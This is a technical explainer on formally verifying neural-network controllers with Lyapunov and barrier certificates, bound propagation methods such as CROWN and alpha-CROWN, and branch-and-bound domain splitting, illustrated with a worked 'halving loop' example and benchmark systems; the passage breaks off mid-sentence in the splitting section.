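# Formal verification of neural-network controllers with bound propagation and domain splitting

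## What a stability or safety certificate has to prove

Formal verification of a neural-network controller proves mathematically that a machine controlled by the network, such as a car following a road or a drone holding its position, behaves as required from every starting condition in a stated range. Neural networks appeal to control engineers because they can represent control rules far more complicated than anything a person would write by hand, and trained networks often do well in trials. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the subject, argues that safety-critical uses such as driving, robotics and power systems need proof as well.

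The usual way to prove stability or safety is to find a certificate, a function of the system's state that satisfies certain inequalities. If the inequalities hold at every state in a region, a theorem of control theory guarantees a property of the system's behavior for all future time. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls such a theorem a proof rule and points out that computer scientists use the same method. To show that a program halts, they look for a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. Failing to find a certificate does not prove that the system lacks the property.

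### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that, together with the control input u, determines what happens next. For a pendulum the state is the angle and the angular velocity, and the input is the torque at the pivot. In discrete time, where a clock divides the motion into steps, the plant is an equation x⁺ = f(x, u), with x⁺ the state one step later. A neural-network controller π takes in the state and puts out the input, u = π(x). Substituting the controller into the plant gives the closed loop,

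x⁺ = g(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which has no free input left, so the starting state fixes the whole trajectory. In continuous time the equation gives a rate of change instead, ẋ = f(x, π(x)). Every proof concerns this equation, and it carries over to the hardware only as far as the equation describes the hardware.

An equilibrium x* is a state at which the closed loop stays put, such as a pendulum balanced upright or a drone hovering on its mark. A trained network will not output exactly the input that holds the plant there by chance. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ensure that it does by subtracting the network's output at x* from its output everywhere, adding the input u* that the equilibrium needs, and clipping the result to what the motors can deliver. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural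 Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that two earlier continuous-time methods mishandled this step, so the intended target was not an equilibrium and the guarantee of convergence to it did not hold.

A system with a single number as its state is small enough to work out by hand. Let the plant be x⁺ = x + 0.5u, and let the controller be a network of two neurons,

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. When x is positive the first neuron puts out x and the second 0, so u = −x. When x is negative the first puts out 0 and the second −x, so again u = −x. The network is a roundabout way of writing −x, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x. From 0.8 it goes to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and on toward the equilibrium at 0. Call it the halving loop.

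### Lyapunov's conditions

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because friction keeps draining its energy and the bottom is the only place where it has none left to lose. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov generalized the idea: any function that behaves like the marble's energy will do, whether or not it corresponds to a physical energy. In discrete time a Lyapunov function V on a set S must satisfy

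- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) at every state in S, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

Lyapunov's theorem then states that if S is forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it once inside, every trajectory that starts in S converges to x*. The region of attraction (ROA) is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to x*. A certificate proves that S is part of the ROA, which may be much larger than S.

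Designers can satisfy the first two conditions by the way they build V. One of Yang and colleagues' two designs, for example, is a quadratic function with its minimum fixed at x*. That leaves the third condition, which it is convenient to write with everything on one side as the decrease residual

F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x),

so that stability needs F(x) ≤ 0 throughout S. For the halving loop take V = x² and κ = 0.1. One step later V has the value (0.5x)² = 0.25x², and so F = 0.25x² − 0.9x² = −0.65x². The residual is never positive, and the certificate is valid.

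The inequalities force the state to converge to x*. Applying the third condition repeatedly gives V(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x₀), so V tends to zero. With κ = 0.1, V is below a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps and below a hundredth after 44. In the halving loop, V falls much faster, losing three quarters of its value at every step. On a closed and bounded set, a continuous V that vanishes only at x* has a positive minimum outside any small neighborhood of x*. Once V falls below that minimum, the state must be inside the neighborhood.

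The theorem does not need a fixed rate κ. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove convergence from nearby states when V decreases at every state other than x*. Suppose V leveled off at some c > 0. The trajectory would then stay in a closed shell of states around x*. The one-step drop in V is continuous and positive on that shell, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. Each further step would lower V by at least γ, so V would eventually fall below c, a contradiction. If V is only known never to increase, a trajectory that starts near x* stays near it but may not converge to it.

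A certificate can fail if S is not forward invariant. Take a system with two coordinates, check the inequality over the square where each lies between −1 and 1, and let V = x₁² + x₂². Suppose the closed loop sends the corner (1, 1) to (1.3, 0). V falls from 2 to 1.69, below the permitted 1.8, so the inequality holds at the corner. But the new state lies outside the square, where the inequality has not been checked, and V may grow without limit from there.

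A certificate can avoid this problem by covering only part of the square. Let S be the set of states in the square where V is below a chosen level ρ, and require that one step from any state in S lands in the square. Since V decreases, it is still below ρ after the step, so the new state is also in S and the same argument applies to the next step. Yang and colleagues prove the general case with this short argument. A state in the square with V at or above ρ gets no guarantee, even if the decrease inequality holds there.

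In continuous time, the condition bounds the rate of change of V along the trajectory instead of comparing V at successive states. This rate is the dot product of the gradient of V and the velocity of the state, ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), and it must be at most −κV(x). V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). Forward invariance still needs a separate proof.

### Stability and safety

Stability means that the system returns to a particular point, while safety means that it never enters a bad set of states. Neither implies the other. Making the motor in the halving loop four times as strong changes the plant to x⁺ = x + 2u, and the same controller then produces x⁺ = −x. A trajectory that starts at 0.8 alternates between 0.8 and −0.8 forever. It is safe if the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, but it never converges. A car that always returns to the middle of its lane, but sometimes crosses into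 the opposite lane on the way, is stable but unsafe.

The certificate for safety is a barrier function h, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set and so equals zero on its edge. The barrier condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, more slowly as the state nears the edge, and not at all on the edge. A trajectory that starts in the safe set therefore cannot leave it. The condition does not require the state to converge to any particular point.

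The two kinds of certificate overlap. A Lyapunov function proves both that S is forward invariant and that the system converges, so if S contains no bad states, it also proves safety. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes stability as a relatively strong guarantee. When the task has no natural resting point, as with a vehicle weaving through traffic, a barrier function can prove safety without requiring convergence.

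### Why testing is not proof

A test checks only finitely many of the infinitely many states in a region, so a network can satisfy Lyapunov's conditions at every sampled state and still violate them in between. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to explain why training alone cannot produce a certificate. Even a large sample can leave wide gaps. An even grid of a million states over twelve coordinates has only about three values per coordinate.

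Li and colleagues (2025) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function V for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. They simulated more than a million trajectories from inside the claimed region, and all of them converged. They also ran a gradient search, which starts from many states and moves each one in the direction that worsens the violation. Given more time and more restarts, the search often still found states where the Lyapunov inequality failed. Both results can be true because a quadrotor can reach its target even if V rises briefly along the way. The simulations are decent evidence that the controller works, but the certificate as it stood was false.

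Their experiments on smaller systems showed the same gap. When they stopped training after its first stage, the resulting controllers for a cart balancing a pole passed the trajectory test but failed the gradient search in every run. A gradient search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) collects networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that strong search methods of this kind miss.

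In one respect, though, a proof over all states is less work than a simulation, because it only has to cover one step. If every state in S moves to another state in S with a smaller V, the same is true of the next state, so there is no need to reason over several steps, as Shi and colleagues also observe. The main alternative, reachability analysis, does follow the system through time. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes how it computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could occupy after one step, then after two, and so on. Each computed set is somewhat too large, and the excess carries into the next, so the estimate grows looser over time. A certificate avoids this accumulation, but someone first has to find V or h.

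### What a verifier takes in and gives back

The verifier is the program that checks the inequalities. Much of the recent work on Lyapunov certificates uses α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026. It works on boxes, which are sets of states with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate, such as the square above. Sets like S have curved edges that depend on V, so the verifier has to check the whole surrounding box, using a statement that exempts states where V is too large.

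The program returns one of three answers:

- *Verified*: the inequality holds at every state in the box.
- *Falsified*: the program has found a counterexample, a concrete state at which the inequality fails.
- *Unknown*: the time limit ran out before the program could settle the matter.

A counterexample is easy to check by putting the state into the formula. With the overpowered motor, V does not change from one step to the next, so F = x² − 0.9x² = 0.1x², and x = 1 is a counterexample with F = 0.1. A counterexample refutes the certificate but not necessarily the controller. For the original halving loop, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.8 gives F = 0.25x² − 0.2x² = 0.05x², which is positive everywhere except at 0. The certificate fails because V falls by only 75 percent per step, not the required 80, but the loop converges exactly as before.

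A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Without soundness, a "verified" result would guarantee nothing, but soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always returned "unknown" would meet it. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats finishing in finite time as a third property, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes it in completeness.

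The competition's scoring reflects how seriously the field takes wrong answers. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and none for "unknown", but loses 150 for an error. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that the organizers can run through the network. Such errors do occur, because a verifier based on a sound method can still contain programming mistakes. The hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

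The correct answer for the halving loop over the box from −1 to 1 is "verified", as a person can see by simplifying the two neurons to −x. α,β-CROWN instead works through the calculation one operation at a time (two ReLUs, an addition, a square and so on) and replaces each nonlinear operation with bounds guaranteed to contain it. These bounds are looser than the true values, and F equals −0.65x², so the margin for error shrinks to zero as x approaches 0. Whether a verifier can prove the property, even though it is true, therefore depends on how tight the bounds are. Older solvers that treat such formulas exactly avoid this looseness but take much longer.

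### The benchmark systems

Researchers often test these methods on the same few systems. Shi and colleagues test on all the systems in the table below, using the boxes in the last column.

| System | Task | State coordinates | Number | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Swing up and balance upright | Angle, angular velocity | 2 | ±12 in each |
| Vehicle path tracking | Follow a path | Distance from the path, heading error | 2 | ±3 in each |
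| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Cart position, pole angle, their velocities | 4 | ±1 in each |
| Planar vertical-take-off aircraft (PVTOL) | Hover in a vertical plane | Two positions, tilt, their velocities | 6 | ±0.75 to ±4 |
| Planar quadrotor | Hover in a vertical plane | Two positions, tilt, their velocities | 6 | ±0.75 to ±4 |
| Planar quadrotor with estimated state | Hold a constant height using a distance sensor | Four states, four estimation errors | 8 | ±0.05 to ±0.63 |

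The last row has eight coordinates because the controller cannot observe the full state. A second network estimates the state from the sensor readings, so the proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error in the box. The simple path-tracking vehicle in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) has a one-meter wheelbase and drives around a circle of ten meters' radius at a constant two meters per second, with the steering angle as its only control. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still uses this vehicle and the pendulum as its two test cases.

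The networks are tiny by the standards of modern machine learning. Yang and colleagues control the pendulum with four layers of eight neurons and the six-state quadrotor with two such layers. The number of state coordinates is a harder constraint than network size. Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes for the two-state pendulum, 64 for the six-state quadrotor and 256 for the eight-state quadrotor.

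## How a verifier bounds a closed loop over a box of states

A verifier proves F(x) ≤ 0 over a box by computing an upper bound on F that holds throughout the box. If the bound is zero or less, the inequality holds at every state in the box. If it is positive, the result is inconclusive, because F may be positive somewhere or the bound may simply be too high. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classifies the main methods of this kind (interval bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN) as sound but incomplete. They differ in how far the bound lies above the true maximum of F and in how long it takes to compute.

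### The computation graph

The plant, the controller and V together make one function, with the state x going in and F coming out. The verifier stores this function as a computation graph, a chart of elementary operations in which each node performs one step on the results of earlier nodes and no path loops back. For the halving loop the nodes are

- r₁ = ReLU(x) and r₂ = ReLU(−x), the two neurons;
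- u = −r₁ + r₂, the controller's output;
- x⁺ = x + 0.5u, the plant;
- s₁ = (x⁺)² and s₂ = x², the values of V at the next state and the present one;
- F = s₁ − 0.9s₂.

The state enters this graph at four points: at each neuron, in the plant equation and in s₂. That repetition causes most of the difficulty in what follows.

A graph can contain any operation for which the verifier has a bounding rule. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues list arithmetic, powers, exponentials, trigonometric functions, common neural-network activations, and the maximum and minimum of several values. These operations can express most equations of motion, and clipping can represent motor limits. Shi and colleagues also put the side conditions into the graph, so that a single output number covers the decrease of V, the exemption for states where V is too large, and the requirement that the next state stay in the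 box. In continuous time, where the condition involves the gradient of V, the verifier adds nodes that compute the gradient.

Researchers used to derive bounds by hand for each new network design. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* with auto_LiRPA (automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), the program α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds. The program needs one rule per type of operation and combines the rules by following the network's computation graph, much as machine-learning software computes gradients automatically.

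### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every node, starting from the limits on x. It takes very little computation, since it computes two numbers per node where an ordinary evaluation computes one.

For the halving loop on the box [0.5, 1], r₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and r₂ is 0, so u lies between −1 and −0.5. The next state x + 0.5u is at most 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Its square s₁ is therefore at most 0.5625, while 0.9s₂ is at least 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so F ≤ 0.5625 − 0.225 = 0.3375. But F equals −0.65x², whose maximum on this box is −0.1625, at x = 0.5. The certificate is therefore valid on this box, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it because its upper bound on F is positive.

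The method fails because it uses the worst value of x separately at each place where x appears. The bound x⁺ = 0.75 uses x = 1 in the plant and x = 0.5 in the controller, although both have the same x. Simplifying the closed loop by hand to x⁺ = 0.5x removes this inconsistency, so the next state lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and F ≤ 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025. This bound is still positive because its two terms use different values of x: V at the next state is 0.25 when x = 1, while 0.9V at the present state is 0.225 when x = 0.5.

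The full interval bound exceeds the true maximum by 0.5. Of that, 0.3125 comes from losing the dependency between the state and the control input, and 0.1875 from losing the dependency between V now and V one step later. Interval arithmetic generally gives loose bounds on Lyapunov conditions because F is the difference between two quantities that tend to rise and fall together.

### Linear relaxations

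Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formula until the last step. For each operation, it needs one linear function that stays below the operation and another that stays above it over the range of inputs the box allows. This pair is called a linear relaxation. Addition and multiplication by a constant are already linear, so their relaxations are exact.

For a ReLU whose input z lies between a and b, there are three cases:

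- if b ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0;
- if a ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z;
- if a < 0 < b, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Only a neuron whose input range [a, b] includes both negative and positive values, called an unstable neuron, introduces any error. Its upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. Its lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can choose the slope α. CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and others published in 2018, sets α to 1 if b is larger than |a| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

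The function z² curves upward, so for z between a and b it is at most the chord (a + b)z − ab and at least the tangent 2tz − t² at any point t.

Bounding sine takes more care because it curves both ways. Between 0 and π it curves downward, so the chord gives the lower bound and a tangent the upper. Between −π and 0 the roles swap. If the input range includes zero, as it does for a pendulum that can lean to either side, Li and colleagues use a tangent for both bounds. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) first test whether the chord is valid and keep it if so. Otherwise they use a tangent with an adjustable point of contact. When the range contains several peaks, a binary search finds how far that point can move before the tangent crosses the curve.

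Products of two varying quantities are common in equations of motion. A drone's sideways acceleration, for instance, is its thrust multiplied by the sine of its tilt and divided by its mass. If y lies between a and b, and z between c and d, then

- yz ≥ cy + az − ac and yz ≥ dy + bz − bd;
- yz ≤ cy + bz − bc and yz ≤ dy + az − ad.

These four planes are the McCormick envelopes. Each comes from expanding the product of two quantities that cannot be negative. The first, for example, comes from (y − a)(z − c) ≥ 0. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and any weighted average of the two upper planes is a valid upper bound.

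### The backward pass

To combine the relaxations, the verifier works backward from F to x, replacing each quantity with a bound in terms of its inputs. For the halving loop on [0.5, 1], it starts from the exact expression F = s₁ − 0.9s₂. To bound F from above, it replaces s₁ with an upper bound, because s₁ has a positive coefficient. It replaces s₂ with a lower bound, because s₂ has a negative coefficient and subtracting too little can only raise the result.

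The next state lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the chord gives s₁ ≤ 0.75x⁺ − 0.125. The tangent at the middle of the box, 0.75, gives s₂ ≥ 1.5x − 0.5625. The remaining steps are exact on this box because neither neuron is unstable.

| Quantities replaced | Upper bound on F |
|---|---|
| None yet | s₁ − 0.9s₂ |
| The two squares | 0.75x⁺ − 1.35x + 0.38125 |
| The next state, x⁺ = x + 0.5u | −0.6x + 0.375u + 0.38125 |
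| The control input, u = −r₁ + r₂ | −0.6x − 0.375r₁ + 0.375r₂ + 0.38125 |
| The neurons, r₁ = x and r₂ = 0 | −0.975x + 0.38125 |

The last line is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals about −0.106. This is negative, so the verifier has certified the box.

The verifier preserves the dependency because it adds up the coefficients of x before it chooses a value for x. On this box, x influences F through V at the present state (−1.35), directly through the plant (+0.75) and through the controller (−0.375). These coefficients sum to −0.975, and the verifier then uses a single value of x for all three. The bound still exceeds the true maximum by about 0.056, but only because the verifier replaces curves with lines. At x = 0.5, the tangent scaled by 0.9 lies below 0.9x² by exactly this amount.

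The general rule has the same form. Suppose a node computes h(z), with the lower line pz + q and the upper line Pz + Q, and has coefficient k in the current upper bound. Write k⁺ for k if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and k⁻ for k if it is negative and 0 otherwise. Then

k·h(z) ≤ (k⁺P + k⁻p)z + k⁺Q + k⁻q.

With vectors and matrices, the verifier applies this split to each entry. It processes a node only after every node that uses its result, so it has already collected the contributions from all routes. For a lower bound, the upper and lower lines swap roles. Li and colleagues describe the lower-bound version because they write the stability condition as V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0.

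At the end, the verifier has a linear function of the state coordinates. It maximizes this function over the box by setting each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each with a negative coefficient to its lower limit, which requires no search.

Xu and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound. When the pass ends, only the inputs still have non-zero coefficients, and the resulting linear functions satisfy

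A·x + d ≤ F(x) ≤ A′·x + d′ for every x in the box.

The bounds are valid because the pass begins with an equality, and no replacement lowers the upper bound or raises the lower bound. The replacements end because the graph has finitely many nodes and no loops. The theorem requires only that each relaxation be valid, so a poor but valid relaxation loosens the bounds without making them false.

One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can run passes on tens of thousands of boxes at once.

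### Ranges for the intermediate values

The verifier could draw the chord for s₁ only because it already had a range for x⁺. Every relaxation of a nonlinear operation needs such a range for its inputs, and the tightness of the final bound depends on how tight that range is.

The tightest standard way to bound an intermediate quantity is to treat it as the output of a smaller graph and run a separate backward pass on it. For x⁺ in the halving loop, this gives exactly 0.5x, so the range is 0.25 to 0.5, whereas interval arithmetic gives 0 to 0.75. With the wider range, the chord becomes 0.75x⁺, the backward pass ends at −0.975x + 0.50625, and the bound on F is about 0.019. The verifier then cannot certify the box, even though it used linear bounds for everything except that range.

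Running a separate backward pass for every neuron requires roughly as many passes as there are neurons. Xu and colleagues rule this out for training large image classifiers, so they use interval arithmetic for the intermediate ranges and a backward pass only for the output. Forward propagation instead carries linear functions of the inputs from the start of the graph toward the output, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. An image has thousands of inputs, while the benchmark control systems have two to eight state coordinates and small networks, so methods that require too much computation for image recognition can be practical here.

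Xu and colleagues use a small network to show the gain from forward propagation. The network has two inputs, and its first layer computes 2x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂. Raising x₁ increases the first and decreases the second, so the two cannot reach their maxima together. A neuron in the next layer that combines them has a true maximum of 20, for which interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 32 and linear bounds give about 24.

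The difference can be much larger in a bigger network. Xu and colleagues also tested a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that classified the sentiment of sentences. They tried to prove that replacing one word with a synonym would not change a correct answer. Interval arithmetic proved this for 0.6 percent of the test sentences, forward propagation for 60.6 percent, and forward propagation followed by a backward pass for 65.0 percent. But on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, neither linear method proved any case. Xu and colleagues had trained both networks in the ordinary way. Training a transformer with interval bounds in its loss raised the proven share to 76.9 percent.

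### Optimized slopes

On the box [0.5, 1], the two neurons of the halving loop caused no error because x did not change sign. On [−1, 1], both are unstable. The largest possible next state is 0.5, but interval arithmetic treats r₁ and r₂ as independent values between 0 and 1, so it bounds u between −1 and 1 and gives an upper bound of 1.5 on x⁺.

For a linear bound, write x⁺ = x − 0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂. An upper bound needs the lower line for r₁, which is αx, and the upper line for r₂, which is 0.5 − 0.5x. This gives

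x⁺ ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25,

which is at most 1 − 0.5α on the box. The input range is symmetric, so CROWN's rule sets α to 0, and the bound is 1. Setting α to 1 gives 0.5, which is exact.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a good one without risking a false proof. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this idea, now known as α-CROWN. The verifier computes a bound, calculates how it would change with each slope, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent and repeats. It can stop at any time and keep the best bound found. When the verifier also splits the problem according to the signs of unstable neurons, it has a second set of adjustable numbers, β. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that optimizing both sets works best and that β matters more than the slopes.

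The point where a tangent touches its curve can be adjusted in the same way. In the halving loop on [0.5, 1], moving the tangent for s₂ from 0.75 to 0.5 changes the bound on F from −0.106 to exactly −0.1625. It also lowers the bound computed with the poor interval range for x⁺ from 0.019 to −0.0375, so that calculation now succeeds. The tangent at 0.5 works better because F reaches its maximum there, even though the tangent at 0.75 approximates x² better over the whole box.

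Earlier work had found the planes that lie closest to a product on average, but Shi, Jin and colleagues argued that the closest planes for one node need not give the tightest bound on the final output. They therefore let the verifier choose the weights in the average of the two McCormick planes, and added adjustable tangents for sine and for GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds if their slopes are chosen badly. Suppose the input to a single ReLU lies between −1 and 2. CROWN's rule gives the lower line a slope of 1, so the lower bound on the output is −1, although a ReLU is never negative and interval arithmetic correctly gives 0. Xu and colleagues note that a slope of 0 avoids this problem and makes the relaxation provably tighter than the interval one. Optimizing the slopes takes more computation, since each adjustment requires another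 pass through the graph.

### Bounds from derivatives

Another family of bounds evaluates F at the middle of the box and limits how much it can rise on the way to the edge. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use three such bounds in continuous time. Let m be the midpoint of the box, v the vector of its half-widths and ‖v‖ the length of that vector. Written as upper bounds on F, they are

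- zeroth order: F(x) ≤ F(m) + K‖v‖, where K is a Lipschitz constant, meaning a limit on the steepness of F;
- first order: F(x) ≤ F(m) + |∇F(m)|·v + ½H‖v‖², where H limits the second derivatives;
- second order: the same, except that the actual second derivatives at m replace H, and an extra term limits the effect of the third derivatives.

The first-order and second-order bounds come from Taylor's theorem. The verifier computes every bound that the function is smooth enough to allow and keeps the tightest.

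On the box [0.5, 1], the halving loop has F(m) = −0.366 and a steepness of at most 1.3, so the zeroth-order bound is −0.366 + 1.3 × 0.25 = −0.041. The gradient at the midpoint is −0.975 and the second derivative is −1.3 everywhere, so the first-order bound is −0.366 + 0.244 + 0.041 = −0.081. Both certify the box, though less tightly than the linear bound of −0.106. The second-order bound is no better here because it uses the absolute value of the second derivative, even though F curves downward. Keeping the sign would give the exact answer.

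Higher-order bounds have an advantage on small boxes because halving a box halves the error of the zeroth-order bound but quarters that of the first-order bound. Wei and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the number of boxes their verifier may have to examine to reach a required accuracy. With four state coordinates, requiring ten times the accuracy can multiply the limit by 10,000 for zeroth-order bounds and by 100 for first-order ones.

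The method needs bounds on the derivatives of the neural networks, and these bounds can be very large for an ordinary network. Wei and colleagues therefore use networks whose layers cannot amplify a change in their input, apart from one fixed overall factor. They derive formulas for computing the bounds of these networks from the weights. The second-derivative bound grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the third-derivative bound grows with the square of that number. In their comparison, the second-derivative bound grew much faster for unconstrained networks.

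The table gives measured times for checking the decrease condition on one graphics processor. The pendulum and cart-pole rows cover Lyapunov networks of two to four layers, and the last row covers a two-layer network for a factory robot arm with four joints.

| System | State coordinates | Zeroth-order bounds only | With higher-order bounds | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.17–0.19 s | 0.62–0.71 s | 4.4–8.8 s |
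| Cart-pole | 4 | Over 4 h | 13–78 s | Numerical failure |
| Robot arm | 8 | Over 12 h | 9.5 h | Internal error |

Verification with the higher-order bounds was slower on the pendulum, where even crude bounds let it finish quickly and computing the extra derivatives only adds time. On the cart-pole, it took about a minute with the higher-order bounds, while Wei and colleagues abandoned the run without them.

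The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less clear. Its failures on the cart-pole and the arm were software faults, so they aren't evidence about the tightness of linear bounds. Both programs completed the easier proof that V is positive away from the equilibrium. For a six-state quadrotor, the derivative method took 0.8 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 14. For the arm, they took about 9 and 11 seconds. To prove that a small ball around the arm's equilibrium lies inside the certified region, α,β-CROWN took 0.46 seconds and the derivative method took 7.7, or 0.34 once both worked on the same simplified shape. Wei and colleagues had also designed the networks to have small derivatives. They measured total solving times, which depend on how many boxes a program can process per second as well as on how tight each bound is.

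The derivative bounds for the networks hold over the whole space of states, so they can be far too large for a particular box. For the robot arm, Wei and colleagues computed local bounds with interval arithmetic to speed up the proof. Taylor's theorem also needs smooth functions, but ReLU controllers and motor limits have kinks. Wei and colleagues therefore expand only V and the plant, and bound the controller's change by its Lipschitz constant, which is 3 for their robot arm and 84 for their cart-pole. The resulting error shrinks only in proportion to the box's size, so a controller that reacts strongly to small changes needs smaller boxes. A backward pass avoids this particular problem because it keeps the control input as a function of the state.

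### Products of uncertain terms

The lower McCormick plane cy + az − ac falls below the product yz by exactly (y − a)(z − c), where a and c are the lower limits of y and z. This error is zero when either factor is at its lower limit. It is largest when both are at their upper limits, where it equals the product of the two ranges' widths. If one factor has a known, fixed value, the product is linear and the error is zero everywhere. If both ranges are wide, the error can exceed the quantity being bounded.

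Wei and colleagues' quadrotor has a mass of 2 kilograms, a tilt within ±0.3 radians, and two rotors that can each produce between −7.19 and 26.81 newtons. If the verifier uses only these limits, the sine of the tilt has a range 0.59 wide and the total thrust a range of 68 newtons. A single plane's estimate of the sideways acceleration can then be off by 0.59 × 68 / 2, or about 20 meters per second squared, which is twice the acceleration of gravity. A tight bound on the controller's output narrows the range of thrust and shrinks this error in proportion, which is another reason the intermediate ranges matter.

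Bounds on a product can also be loose when its two factors depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the graph contains x·x as an ordinary multiplication, the relaxation treats the factors as independent and permits values as low as −1. If the graph contains the square of x as a single operation, the lower bound is 0. The same plant can therefore get different bounds depending on how the engineer writes the graph, which affects how hard the proof is.

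Experiments on networks that contain products are consistent with this, although they do not isolate the effect. Shi, Jin and colleagues tested three image classifiers built on self-attention, which multiplies quantities computed by the network with one another. Without splitting, bounds proved 444 of at most 463 provable cases in the smallest network, but only 176 of at most 482 in the largest. Depth and size also loosen bounds, because errors in early layers widen the ranges that later layers use. Strong curvature loosens them too. On a network with sine activations, splitting raised the share of proven cases from 4 to 60 percent.

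For a Lyapunov condition, the starting box is usually the entire region of interest, and Shi and colleagues describe the bounds over such a region as extremely loose. But the relaxation errors shrink quickly as the box gets smaller. Cutting the quadrotor's tilt and thrust ranges to a tenth of their size reduces the possible error in its acceleration from 20 meters per second squared to 0.2.

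## How the state domain is split and pruned

When a verifier cannot prove F ≤ 0 over a whole region in one pass, it splits the region into smaller boxes, bounds F on each, and splits again any box whose upper bound is still positive. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, works because the bounds tighten quickly as a box shrinks. With enough time, it can prove almost any true inequality. Its running time depends mostly on how many boxes it must examine.

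### The search

In α,β-CROWN, as Li and colleagues describe it, the search keeps a stack of boxes that still need a proof. At the start the stack holds one box, the whole region. The program then repeats four steps:

1. take a batch of boxes off the stack;
2. compute an upper bound on F over every box in the batch, in parallel on the graphics processor;
3. discard each box whose bound is zero or less;
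4. cut each remaining box in half along one coordinate and put both halves on the stack.

When the stack is empty, the discarded boxes together cover the region, and F ≤ 0 holds on each of them, so it holds throughout the region. A bad choice of cuts makes the search longer but doesn't affect the validity of the proof.

These four steps cannot detect a false inequality, because a box that contains a counterexample fails at every size and the program would keep splitting it forever. The program therefore also searches for counterexamples, first with projected gradient descent, a gradient search that returns any state that leaves the box to it. If this finds none, the program computes bounds once over the whole region and starts splitting only if those bounds do not prove the inequality. It repeats the gradient search inside the smaller boxes, where a counterexample may be easier to find. The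 user also sets a time limit (360 seconds by default), after which the program returns "unknown".

If F is below zero by a fixed margin everywhere, the search is certain to finish, provided the cuts eventually shrink every side of every box. The error of the bound shrinks with the box, so every box below a certain size passes. If F is positive at some state, it is also positive at all nearby states, so once the boxes are small enough, any state the program tests in the box containing that state is a counterexample. Neither argument covers the case where the maximum of F is exactly zero. A Lyapunov condition always falls into this case because F is zero at the equilibrium.

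The order in which the program takes boxes off the stack matters mainly when the inequality is false, because some orders reach the counterexample sooner. If the inequality is true and the splitting rule is fixed, the program examines the same boxes in any order. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) proposes an alternative to breadth-first order.

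### The search stalls at the equilibrium

In the halving loop on [−1, 1], both neurons are unstable and the upper bound on F is 0.25 at best, so the search splits the box at 0. Both neurons are stable on each half, [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. The halves are mirror images, so following the right one is enough.

On any box [l, u] with l ≥ 0, the true maximum of F is −0.65l². The backward pass, with its tangent at the middle of the box, gives an upper bound that is too high by exactly 0.225(u − l)². The box therefore passes if

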